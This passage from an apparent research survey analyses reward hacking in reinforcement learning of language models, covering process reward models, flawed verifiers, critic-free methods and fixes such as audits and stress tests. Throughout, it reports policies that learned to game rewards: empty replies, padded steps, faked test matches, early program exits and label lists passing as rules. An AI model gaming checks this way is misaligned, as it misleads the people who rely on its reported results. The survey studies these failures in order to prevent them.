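In one example of step-splitting, a solution grew from 19 steps to 39 during training. If one step is wrong, the extra steps raise the share of correct steps only from 94.7 to 97.4 per cent, which adds about 0.01 to the reward. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within the group, so when all the responses get the same verdict, even a difference this small can produce a full-sized advantage.

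Averaging PRM scores has the same weakness when the average is combined with a reliable reward. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) added average PRM scores to a reward for correct answers, and reports that the policy learned to write verbose, repetitive steps and its accuracy fell below that of ordinary GRPO. Using the PRM only to choose which responses to train on avoided the problem and improved accuracy.

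### Two PRMs from the same solutions

Human labels do not necessarily make a PRM harder to exploit. Gadetsky and colleagues trained two PRMs from the same 14-billion-parameter model on the same solutions, one with human judgements of each step and the other without labels of any kind.

To train without labels, they guess that the first mistake is at step j, write a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after step j, and ask how probable a language model finds those signs:

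S(j) = log pⱼ⁻ + Σ log pₜ⁺, summed over t < j

Here pₜ⁺ and pₜ⁻ are the model's probabilities for a plus and a minus after step t. For a solution with no mistake, every step gets a plus. The method scores about 13 solutions together so that the model can use the earlier ones as examples. It then trains the PRM to pick the positions with the highest total.

Gadetsky and colleagues then trained three policies on each PRM's scores for up to 532 iterations, using PURE's minimum-based reward:

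| Policy | PRM with human labels | PRM without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Empty replies from about iteration 30 | One correct step, then a stop, from about iteration 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacking before iteration 50 | No hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacking after several hundred iterations | No hacking |

When asked for the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, the policy trained on the label-free PRM wrote that there were two cases, listed them and stopped. The PRM scored this response at 0.99. The policy trained on the other PRM returned little more than a line break, which that PRM scored at about 0.65.

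The two PRMs differ only in their learning algorithm and their training labels. To separate the effects of these, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM by ordinary supervised learning on labels that the label-free PRM had produced. Qwen2.5-7B still hacked this PRM, but by writing a full solution as one long step instead of sending empty replies. The labels therefore seem to affect the kind of exploit more than the algorithm does, though the evidence comes from a single policy. The long-step exploit may also be fairly harmless, since the answer in the published example is correct, although the PRM no longer judges the steps separately.

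Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems did not reliably delay the hacking. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the PRM trained on human labels, hacking began earlier with the checked answers than without them. This conflicts with Cheng and colleagues' stable mixed run, and with *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), where the reward came from a judging model and known answers for 1 per cent of prompts prevented a late collapse. Hacking may still have occurred because an empty reply earned its full PRM score on the other nine tenths of the problems. It is unclear why this was enough to cause hacking in one project but not in the others.

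### What stress tests can and cannot certify

Developers would rather find exploits before training than during it. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions, using edits that should not change whether a solution is correct. The PRMs had different weaknesses. Inserting steps that restated earlier ones raised the score from Qwen's PRM by more than a tenth in 47.6 per cent of solutions. Math-Shepherd, an older PRM, was more sensitive to reordering, which raised its score by that much in 32.8 per cent.

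EST-PRM's result for Qwen's PRM need not conflict with Tiwari and colleagues' finding that the PRM's scores were insensitive to wording. Tiwari and colleagues lengthened the wording and used the lowest score, whereas EST-PRM added whole steps and analysed average scores. A PRM's robustness therefore has to be tested together with the rule that combines its scores.

A fixed list of edits can reveal only the exploits its designers thought of. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, searched more widely by changing the final answers of correct solutions to wrong ones and looking for accompanying edits that would still raise the score. They sorted the edits into 25 cells by type and size and kept the most successful edit in each cell, so that one strong edit could not displace the rest.

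On 107 school-level problems, the search found 44 exploits of Qwen's PRM when the reward was the average step score, with a largest gain of 0.294, but only one when the reward was the lowest step score. Nearly all the successful edits added steps that scored above the average, and filler worked as well as fake checking. On harder problems, the search found 41 exploits with the average and 19 with the lowest score, but the largest gains were 0.232 and 0.020. Another PRM had hundreds of exploits, none with a gain above 0.005, so the number of exploits means little without the size of the gains.

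The search was no better than trying all 25 cells. Fine-tuning Qwen's PRM on the exploits the search found reduced the number of exploitable problems from 8 to between 2 and 4 of 54 held-out problems. The worst remaining exploit still gained 0.18 to 0.21, compared with 0.33 before. Random attacks were equally good training data.

It is tempting to infer that repairing 96 per cent of the cells removes most of the danger. Shihab and Afrin prove that no such rule holds for the worst case, because the most serious exploit may be in a cell that the search missed. In a simulation with 576 cells, the worst remaining exploit was still 62 per cent as large as the original maximum after 96 per cent had been covered and repaired. A worst-case guarantee needs a bound of a different form:

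largest possible gain ≤ ε + L × r

where ε is the largest gain left among the tested attacks, r is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one, and L is the most that the gain can change per unit of distance. Nobody has measured L or r for free text. When Shihab and Afrin put in rough estimates for Qwen's PRM, the bound was 0.48 until every cell had been tested, which is larger than any exploit they had found. They also trained no policies, and a policy can write text that none of their edits would produce.

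### Does a test before training predict the hacking?

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on an artificial task, explaining why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, and a program can work out exactly which of them determined the decision, so the true quality of an explanation can be checked directly.

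Training on the exact score raised true quality from 0.731 to 0.871 on rules the model had not seen, so rewarding intermediate reasoning can work. But when the model was trained on a flawed score that measured only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, that score rose to 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667. The model had learned to cite nearly every feature, in one case eight where three were enough.

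Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each flawed score ranked the worse of two explanations higher. The rate was 21 per cent for the score that encouraged padding. Scores based on slightly outdated rules gave many explanations the wrong mark but ranked them almost correctly, and training on them did no measurable harm. Whether a score was too generous also mattered, because generous errors reward bad habits that the policy can then exaggerate.

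The test predicted the kind of failure better than its size. In all ten runs with a second implementation, the padding score lowered quality by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs. The test is also harder to run on real PRMs, because it requires a trustworthy ranking of the explanations.

### When PRM training improved accuracy

Rahman and colleagues report one of the clearest successes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on their PRM's final verdict and gave no reward unless the response contained exactly one answer and nothing after it. Accuracy averaged 47.4 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, against 43.9 per cent for training on known answers and 34.5 per cent before reinforcement learning. Some of these benchmarks are small, but the PRM-trained model also beat the one trained on known answers over 16 attempts per problem, by about 45 per cent to 41 per cent.

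The format rule and the PRM's written reasoning both seem to have been essential. Without the rule, the policy added solved problems of its own and test accuracy fell to nearly zero. When the PRM judged steps without first writing out its reasoning, accuracy over 16 attempts was about 40 per cent, slightly below the accuracy from training on known answers.

In Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with the label-free PRM also scored higher on average across three benchmarks than policies trained with known answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 47.3 per cent against 43.2, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 54.3 against 52.6. Even with the PRM trained on human labels, the smaller policy reached 45.8 at the last checkpoint before reward hacking. On GSM8K, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found that process rewards alone raised a small model's accuracy from 33.1 to 63.7 per cent, compared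 with 53.8 when only correct answers were rewarded.

These policies started well above the near-zero accuracy in Tiwari and colleagues' runs, so a high score was more likely to mean that a solution was correct. But good starting accuracy isn't sufficient, since Qwen2.5-7B could solve many of its training problems and still learned to stop after one step. Its reward didn't require a finished answer, whereas Rahman and colleagues' format rule did.

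A PRM can also be useful early in training and harmful later. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) combined process and outcome rewards to train a video-editing agent. With a fixed weight on the process reward, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence, and 44.1 per cent of its attempts ran out of room before it delivered a result, compared with 0.3 per cent with the outcome reward alone. After update 30, the process reward was still rising, but the outcome reward had begun to fall. Reducing the process reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the reward hacking. With this schedule, the agent improved on the untrained model by 0.141 on the Fine Cut task, compared with 0.050 with the outcome reward alone. The two methods scored about the same on the other three types of task.

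## How do errors in answer verifiers shape what is learned?

Random verifier errors mostly slow training down, but a verifier that reliably accepts one kind of wrong answer can train the policy to produce it. The verifier's error rate before training is a poor predictor of this. Accepting wrong answers is usually more dangerous than rejecting correct ones, because a wrong rejection only withholds reward from good behaviour.

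A verifier supplies the reward itself, so its errors are errors in R̂ and affect the policy whether or not training uses a critic. Training on such rewards is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### One error rate, two effects

A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Let FPR be the share of wrong responses it accepts and FNR the share of correct responses it rejects. Errors are random if they depend on nothing except whether the response is correct. A correct response then earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, and the difference between them is

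J = 1 − FPR − FNR

If the policy is right with probability p, its average reward is FPR + pJ. Subtracting that average gives the advantages:

correct response: (1 − p)J

wrong response: −pJ

Random errors multiply every advantage by J, which is 1 for a perfect verifier. As long as J is positive, training still makes correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely.

An error is systematic if it depends on something else, such as the format of the answer or a particular word. Suppose 30 per cent of responses are correct, 5 per cent are wrong but have a feature that the verifier always accepts, and 65 per cent are wrong and rejected. The false-positive rate is 5/70, or about 7 per cent. Random errors at the same rate give very different advantages:

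| Response | Perfect verifier | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Wrong, with the feature | −0.30 | −0.28 | 0.65 |
| Wrong, without it | −0.30 | −0.28 | −0.35 |

When the verifier's errors are systematic, the exploit gets the same reward as a correct answer. Which one the policy learns depends partly on how common each is at the start. In the simplified policy that Shang and colleagues studied, a response's logit rises in proportion to its probability times its advantage, so in this example the logit for correct answers rises six times as fast as the logit for the exploit. On a harder problem, where the policy is right 1 per cent of the time and produces the exploit 5 per cent of the time, the exploit's logit rises five times as fast.

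### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the share of wrong answers, w, changes under GRPO:

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, w shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, it only drifts, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. In this model random errors change how long learning takes but not where it ends.

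False negatives also slow learning late in training. GRPO divides by σ, the standard deviation of rewards within a group. As the policy approaches perfection, σ shrinks, which magnifies the remaining signal. If the verifier still rejects some correct answers, σ doesn't shrink to zero, and w, the probability of a wrong answer, eventually falls as 1/t instead of 1/t².

When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with flipped rewards, learning did reverse where J changed sign. But real runs are finite, and in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) list final scores for runs with J = 0.3 of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

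### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted systematic errors in a verifier for sums of decimal numbers. With the correct verifier, both models improved from about 20 to about 90 per cent.

False negatives only delayed learning, even when the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Of the two models, one learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to add text that confused the language detector. Both then got better at arithmetic.

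False positives did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, it soon accepted nearly everything the policy wrote. By about step 50 almost all rewards were equal, so the policy had little left to learn from and accuracy stalled. Accuracy also stalled, at 64.3 per cent, when the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and it fell to 0.6 per cent when the word was "python". Accuracy with the clean verifier was 85.6 per cent.

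The words "Certainly" and "python" differ in what tends to accompany them. A model that opens with "Certainly" can still solve the problem as before, but the model rewarded for "python" started writing code and making up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of responses that contain the feature. In tests with three-word phrases, common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while common phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, as expected if correct answers receive most of the reinforcement.

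The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range around the right answer, keeping only the part above it or only the part below. The verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training produced a worse result, probably because every remaining error pushed the policy in the same direction.

### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

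*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a verifier flaw that nobody introduced on purpose. In its tasks, a model sees descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and must write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A correct rule can be written in many ways, so verifiers commonly check only whether a rule gives the right label to each train shown. A bare list of the eastbound trains also passes that check.

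To catch such lists, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars and run the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails. They tested models on 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty and found about 500 answers that passed the first check but failed the second. Only 40 of these were on the easier half of the tasks. GPT-5 mini produced no such answers at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort.

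They conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR because the other models produced no cases of it, but the comparison is too weak to establish this. One small model, GPT-5 nano, accounts for 368 of the cases, two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR produced none, and the training methods of the OpenAI models are presumed rather than known. The best evidence in the comparison is that Olmo-3 32B produced none, while Olmo-3.1, which had a longer run of the same training, produced 13.

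Helff and colleagues tested this more directly by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the ordinary check and one by the check with renaming. In the first run, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the renaming score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the second run, no gap appeared. There was only one run of each kind, but the runs differed only in the verifier. An answer that described each eastbound train by its full set of features, without naming it, would still pass the renaming check even though it isn't the rule.

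### Leaky tests that did little harm

Programming tasks have a similar weakness, because a wrong program can pass a small set of tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect in a preregistered experiment, with the main predictions and analyses fixed before the data existed. Two groups of runs trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The reward came from the original tests in one group, about three per task, and from about 105 extra tests per task in the other. Each group had five runs of 400 steps.

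The leaky tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the policies trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks. The data ruled out a gap above about 0.75 points. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 accepted programs that had failed the extra tests and judged 48 per cent of them to be wrong. Most of the others had failed because of faults in the extra tests or unclear conventions.

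The share of false positives among rewarded programs did not grow, even in a continuation to 800 steps. A plateau or collapse might have been expected, because these errors were systematic and the same wrong program passes every time. But the untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, and there was no single trick to learn. On the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 of the wrong programs were different. Exploiting a flaw in one task's tests probably doesn't help much on the next task, whereas a list of labels passes on every train problem.

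False positives still pose some risk. In 12 to 14 per cent of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so training rewarded only wrong code. The models were also small and the runs short. A larger policy might find a weakness that the weak test suites share.

Zhang could predict which tasks would produce false positives in training by drawing 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counting those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The rank correlation between this count and the false positives in training was 0.80. The count takes little compute and can help identify which tests to repair, but it does not predict how much harm the faulty tests will do.

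### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training on a flawed verifier turns harmful. They assume that it accepts every correct response. Let a be the share of responses it accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then a(1 − q), and it falls while the reward rises if

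a × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of a)

Suppose the verifier accepts 60 per cent of responses and 30 per cent of those are wrong, so 42 per cent of all responses are both accepted and correct. If the acceptance rate rises to 61 per cent and the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises to 32 per cent, the reward goes up, but the share of all responses that are both accepted and correct falls to about 41.5 per cent.

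Two effects make q grow. The first, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, arises because accepted errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more when they are more common. The second, leakage, arises when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct ones. Leakage can be negative, and if it is negative enough, q shrinks without any intervention.

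They also prove that no monitor can distinguish an exploit from real progress using only the training record, because the rewards, responses and gradients would be the same whichever accepted responses were wrong. The theorem does not cover a person or model that reads the responses and knows something about the task, because that knowledge provides additional information about correctness.

Their remedy uses such information in the form of audits, which reveal whether particular accepted responses are correct. The obvious correction is to push down the probability of the audited errors, but this can also make correct responses less likely, since they share the same parameters. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. If g is the gradient of the reward and h the gradient of the probability of audited errors, the added term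 is

−λₐ ( h − g (g·h)/‖g‖² )

where λₐ sets its strength. To first order this term leaves total acceptance alone, so whatever probability the accepted errors lose, correct responses gain. The guarantee holds if the audits cover the errors the policy makes and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's pull.

They tested it on a model of half a billion parameters that had to replace a string of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of answers, but 2.2 per cent were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2 per cent, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2 per cent. This was a favourable case because the task had one simple exploit, so auditing any instance of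 it gave information about the others. A policy with many unrelated exploits would probably need far more audits.

Egashira and colleagues tried the simpler approach of replacing the verifier with a perfect one on some steps. When they did this on one step in ten, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. Preventing collapse required doing so on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

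### Rules and judging models

Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one of the comparisons that Gupta and Joshi collect, a rule-based checker on competition problems had no false positives and rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers. A language model judging the same benchmark accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of correct ones. J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates, is therefore about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the model. Rule-based checkers do worse outside mathematics, recognising only 35 to 58 per cent of correct answers to general science questions.

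Judging models also tend to be easy to trick into false positives. When given only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase instead of a solution, one open model marked it correct 80.6 per cent of the time on average, and one of OpenAI's reasoning models did so 6.0 per cent of the time. In one training run against a susceptible judge, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs came to consist only of such a phrase. In another experiment, five of the ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty replies, much as policies trained on PRMs do.

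The divide is not strict, however. Gupta and Joshi argue that the direction of the errors depends on what a checker tests and who built it. Helff and colleagues' first verifier, a set of rules, accepted wrong answers because it tested labels and not the rule behind them. One reward model in the survey had a false-positive rate of 2.0 per cent but rejected 39.2 per cent of correct responses.

Many tasks need both kinds of check. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta in which agents use simulated phone apps to send messages, book cabs and so on. Its verifier checks each action that changes something against a reference solution. Details such as which email the agent answered must match exactly, while a language model judges flexible ones such as the wording of a message. On 450 runs labelled by hand, 99 per cent of those the verifier accepted were real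 successes, compared with 53 per cent for a language model that judged everything by itself.

An early version of the verifier still failed in reinforcement learning. In search tasks the verifier checks only one of the agent's actions, its final message to the user, so the verdict depended heavily on the judging model. The agent learned to fill that message with increasingly complicated code-like text that carried no information, and the judge accepted it. Froger and colleagues added the same check on message style to every task and saw no further hacking in later runs. The 450 labelled runs came from agents that had not been trained against the verifier, so a precision of 99 per cent would not by itself have ruled out this kind of failure.

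### Are imperfect verifiers good enough?

Some researchers have concluded that verifier errors do little harm. Gupta and Joshi trace this claim to Plesner and colleagues and to Lv and colleagues, who mostly flipped rewards at random. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of questions, J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) was only 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9 per cent with no flips.

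Tolerance of verifier errors varies a good deal. A Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30 per cent of rewards flipped, although J was 0.4, where the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping up to 15 per cent of whole groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, but flipping 10 per cent of individual responses lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. Wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes lowered scores by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

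Robustness to verifier errors may also depend more on the model than on the verifier. Random rewards improved one Qwen mathematics model by 21.4 points on the same benchmark, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, but one possible explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark before. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

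The claim therefore holds for moderate random errors and, at small scale, for flaws that differ from task to task, but not for errors that a policy can trigger on many tasks with the same behavior. A verifier's measured error rate does not show which kind of error it makes.

### Testing the verifier before training

Developers can look for such habits in advance by fuzzing the verifier, or testing it on large numbers of deliberately flawed responses. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, did this with checkers for arithmetic, calls to software tools and short programs. Versions with common programming mistakes accepted 83, 87 and 56 per cent of the wrong responses, respectively, and stricter versions accepted none. Ray introduced the mistakes deliberately, so these rates are no guide to real verifiers, but the effects of successive fixes are more useful. For arithmetic, requiring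 a clearly marked final answer cut the false positive rate from 83 to 23 per cent. Adding a check for contradictory answers then changed nothing, and stricter number matching removed the remaining false positives.

Ray also tried existing open-source tools. One mathematics checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which contained the right number but not as a proper final answer. A stricter checker accepted none, but it could parse only 76 per cent of all responses, compared with 90 per cent for the first. A third tool, for tool calls, rejected all 80 bad inputs because it could not parse any of them, so the result does not show whether it can tell good calls from bad ones. A false-positive rate of zero therefore means little unless the verifier could parse the responses and also accepted the good ones.

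Zhang's method samples from the untrained model, so it shows the errors that model already makes. Fuzzing can reveal an exploit that the policy has yet to discover, but only if someone has thought of that kind of exploit.

### When the evaluator changes

Closing one loophole may lead the policy to exploit another. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests that it could cheat by faking a match with the expected output, ending the program early or changing the test set-up. By the end of training, its programs passed 86 per cent of the flawed tests, but their pass rate on the complete tests had fallen to 12 per cent from a peak of 49 per cent.

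At step 180, when 40 per cent of responses were hacks, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training the copies under different rewards. In each of three copies, they blocked two of the exploits. Within 60 steps, each copy had moved to the exploit that still earned reward, which made up 85 to 91 per cent of its hacks. They rewarded another copy using the complete tests, and its hack rate dropped to 3 per cent. After 80 steps they switched it back to the flawed tests, and its hack rate rose above 25 per cent again in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

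They interpret this as a lasting ability to reason about what the evaluator checks. After the hacking had nearly stopped, the model could still explain why the tests would accept a fixed set of cheating examples. But much of the quick return may have happened because a policy that still cheats 3 per cent of the time can be rewarded for it immediately, whereas the original model first had to find the exploits. Either way, a low hack rate after a repair does not show that the policy has lost the exploit.

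### What a critic learns from false positives

None of these experiments measured what a critic learns from a verifier's false positives, so what follows is a deduction from the definition of the value function. With a reward of 0 or 1 at the end, the correct value of a state is

V^π(s) = P(correct and accepted | s) + P(wrong and accepted | s)

An accurate critic predicts the sum, including accepted errors. It cannot predict random flips from the text, so these flips only shrink the differences between its values by the factor J. But the critic can learn to recognise the early signs of an exploit.

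Suppose a policy begins 90 per cent of its solutions with an ordinary step, after which it succeeds 40 per cent of the time. It begins the other 10 per cent with a step towards an exploit, after which 90 per cent of solutions end in an error that the verifier accepts and 5 per cent in a correct answer. The critic should predict 0.40 after the ordinary step, 0.95 after the step towards the exploit and 0.455 before either step. The step towards the exploit then has an advantage of 0.495, although its advantage under the true objective is −0.315. With strong bootstrapping, nearly all of this credit goes to the token that sets up the exploit, which comes long before the error itself.

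A critic could also keep reinforcing an exploit after developers repair the verifier. If the exploit no longer earns reward but the critic still predicts 0.95 along that path, then with λ = 0.95 and 100 tokens to go, the estimated advantage of the first step is still about 0.49. With λ = 1, which removes bootstrapping, the estimate would turn negative at once. Developers who repair a verifier during a PPO run would therefore be wise to retrain the critic on complete returns before they update the policy again.

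## Does removing the critic change which exploits are learned?

Removing the critic should not stop a policy from learning to exploit the reward, because the policy still maximises R̂. It should only eliminate behaviour that the critic's errors cause. Policies trained without a critic have learned many exploits of the reward, but there seems to be no published experiment that changes only the advantage estimator and measures exploitation against a gold reward or held-out tests, so the evidence for both claims is indirect.

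### What should stay and what should go

A token's expected advantage under PPO is the sum of its true advantage, the reward model's error and the critic's error. RLOO removes only the critic's error, so a phrase that a PRM scores too highly is still reinforced just as strongly. The collapse into short answers that Yuan and colleagues traced to a badly initialised critic should disappear.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates the definition of reward hacking for language models in terms of two reward functions and a set of policies. The definition doesn't include the method of estimating advantages. The critic therefore doesn't affect whether a reward can be hacked, though it might affect whether a particular run finds the hack.

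RLOO and PPO with λ = 1 have the same expected gradient, so on average they push a given policy towards the same exploits. But individual updates are noisy, and an exploit becomes easier to reinforce once it is common. If two exploits earn the same reward, which one becomes common may depend on chance in the first few hundred updates. A critic changes the amount of noise, so it could change which exploit a run finds, or how soon, even when it adds no bias.

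### The closest thing to a direct test

The comparison of PPO, A2C and GRPO by Fu and colleagues comes closest. Hacking appeared with and without a critic, while collapse appeared only with one. Theory predicts this pattern, but the runs differed in more than the estimator. These are the policies' learning rates, in units of 10⁻⁷:

| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 6 | 3 | 20 |
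| Gemma2-9B | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 2 | 1 | 40 |

On Llama3.1-8B, GRPO hacked the reward and A2C did not. A2C's critic may have protected its policy, or GRPO's policy may have moved further because its learning rate was 20 times as high. The fairest comparison is on Gemma2-9B, where PPO and GRPO had the same learning rate and only PPO collapsed.

Even that result may reflect one way of setting up a critic more than critics in general. Fu and colleagues started the PPO critic as a copy of the reward model and set λ to 0.95, the same two defaults Yuan and colleagues had used in the runs where reasoning collapsed.

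All the examples of exploits that Fu and colleagues publish come from PPO. One policy was asked for slides on chip design in aerospace and strung technical words together into nonsense. Another was asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, and it described beaches at length but gave no prices. Without matching examples from GRPO, the experiment shows how often each method hacked the reward but not whether the methods learned the same exploits.

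### Four estimators under one reward

Cheng and colleagues isolated the estimator's effect better. They used RLOO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ and GAE to train Qwen2.5-7B on the same mixture of PRM scores and checked answers. Only GAE uses a critic. All four performed about equally until step 150, and REINFORCE++ had a spike around step 220. GAE learned a little more slowly but was slightly steadier over the last 50 steps. Its forward and backward passes took about 30 per cent longer, and the team chose RLOO.

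The comparison is weak evidence about exploits, because the checked answers had already kept the main mixed run stable. Repeating it with the PRM as the only source of reward would have been more informative. Hacking occurred in every PRM-only run, but Cheng and colleagues do not report any such run with a critic.

Another of their runs weakens the inference that collapse needs a critic. They doubled the weight of the PRM's scores in the mixed reward and trained Qwen2.5-7B again. Until step 360, no response that the verifier marked correct was highly repetitive or reached the length limit. At step 361, some were highly repetitive and also reached the limit, and by step 365 reward and accuracy had dropped sharply. Each step made one update, so the collapse took five updates. Cheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the repetitive responses that the verifier had accepted. Withholding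 the reward from such responses helped little, because the policy learned forms of repetition that their detector missed.

Their usual estimator, RLOO, has no critic, so a sudden collapse can come from the reward alone. Collapse in Fu and colleagues' PPO runs is therefore consistent with critic error but does not prove it.

### Exploits that policies learned without a critic

There is much stronger evidence that critic-free training doesn't prevent reward hacking. The policies that answered every problem with one harmless sentence, or faked matches with a test's expected output, learned to do so under GRPO. Gupta and Joshi give a general reason, which is that in an idealised analysis GRPO raises the probability of success above that of the starting policy for any reward of 0 or 1. "Success" here means whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

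In Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement task, GRPO raised the share of answers the verifier accepted from 69.5 per cent to nearly 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5 per cent to about 2. All five random seeds showed the same pattern. From a second starting model, acceptance rose from 80.5 to 98.8 per cent and correctness fell from 31.2 to 0.5.

Models can also learn the same exploit under different critic-free methods. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained models with a loophole in the reward and tracked a score that rises when a model needs less of its reasoning to earn that reward. With RLOO, the score rose as the model began to use the loophole. With GRPO, it rose sharply at the same time as the reward, and it fell in a model that had no loophole.

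Critic-free methods do differ in how much they hack. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that answer questions about images, using a deliberately extreme reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. A much larger model then judged how many of the outputs were hacks:

| Method | Hacks, by model size |
|---|---|
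| GRPO | 48–53% across sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% across sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2 billion parameters, 48.5% at 4 billion, 45.5% at 8 billion |

Yao and colleagues say GRPO's rate is lower because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which reduces the effect of extreme rewards. If one response in a group of eight contains the phrase, its advantage is 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. They recommend GRPO and advise against RLOO whenever the reward may be unreliable.

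That advice seems too general. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, the RLOO advantage would shrink to 0.6 and GRPO's would still be 2.65. An optimiser such as AdamW evens out much of an overall difference in scale, so scale alone may not explain the result either. RLOO also reached a high reward fastest, so part of the gap may reflect how far each policy had got along the same path. All three methods lack a critic, and the reward had only one exploit to find, so the experiment can't show whether a critic would change which exploit is learned.

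### A safeguard that works without a critic

One argument for keeping the critic is that some safeguards depend on it. BSPO, for example, makes the critic pessimistic about unfamiliar text. But Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard for critic-free training in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They start from the sign of a response's advantage, which determines whether the response's own term in the update makes it more or less likely. They argue that a flawed reward model does the most harm when it gets that sign wrong.

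The reward models in question compute a score as a weighted sum of features, w·h(x, y) plus a constant. Under Dr. GRPO, the smallest change in the weights w that could flip the sign of response j's advantage is

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖

where hⱼ is the response's feature vector and h̄ the group's average. A response that scores only slightly above average despite very unusual features has a small Δⱼ, so its sign is fragile. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, which shrinks fragile advantages and reverses the most fragile ones.

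The method had the highest win rate in most settings on summarisation and instruction-following tasks with a gold reward model, against alternatives that included plain Dr. GRPO, an ensemble of reward models and BSPO. A designer who drops the critic therefore doesn't have to give up protection against reward errors. But the method considers only changes to the reward model's last layer. If the features don't distinguish flattery from helpfulness, an inflated score can still look robust.

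### Where PPO leads and where GRPO catches up

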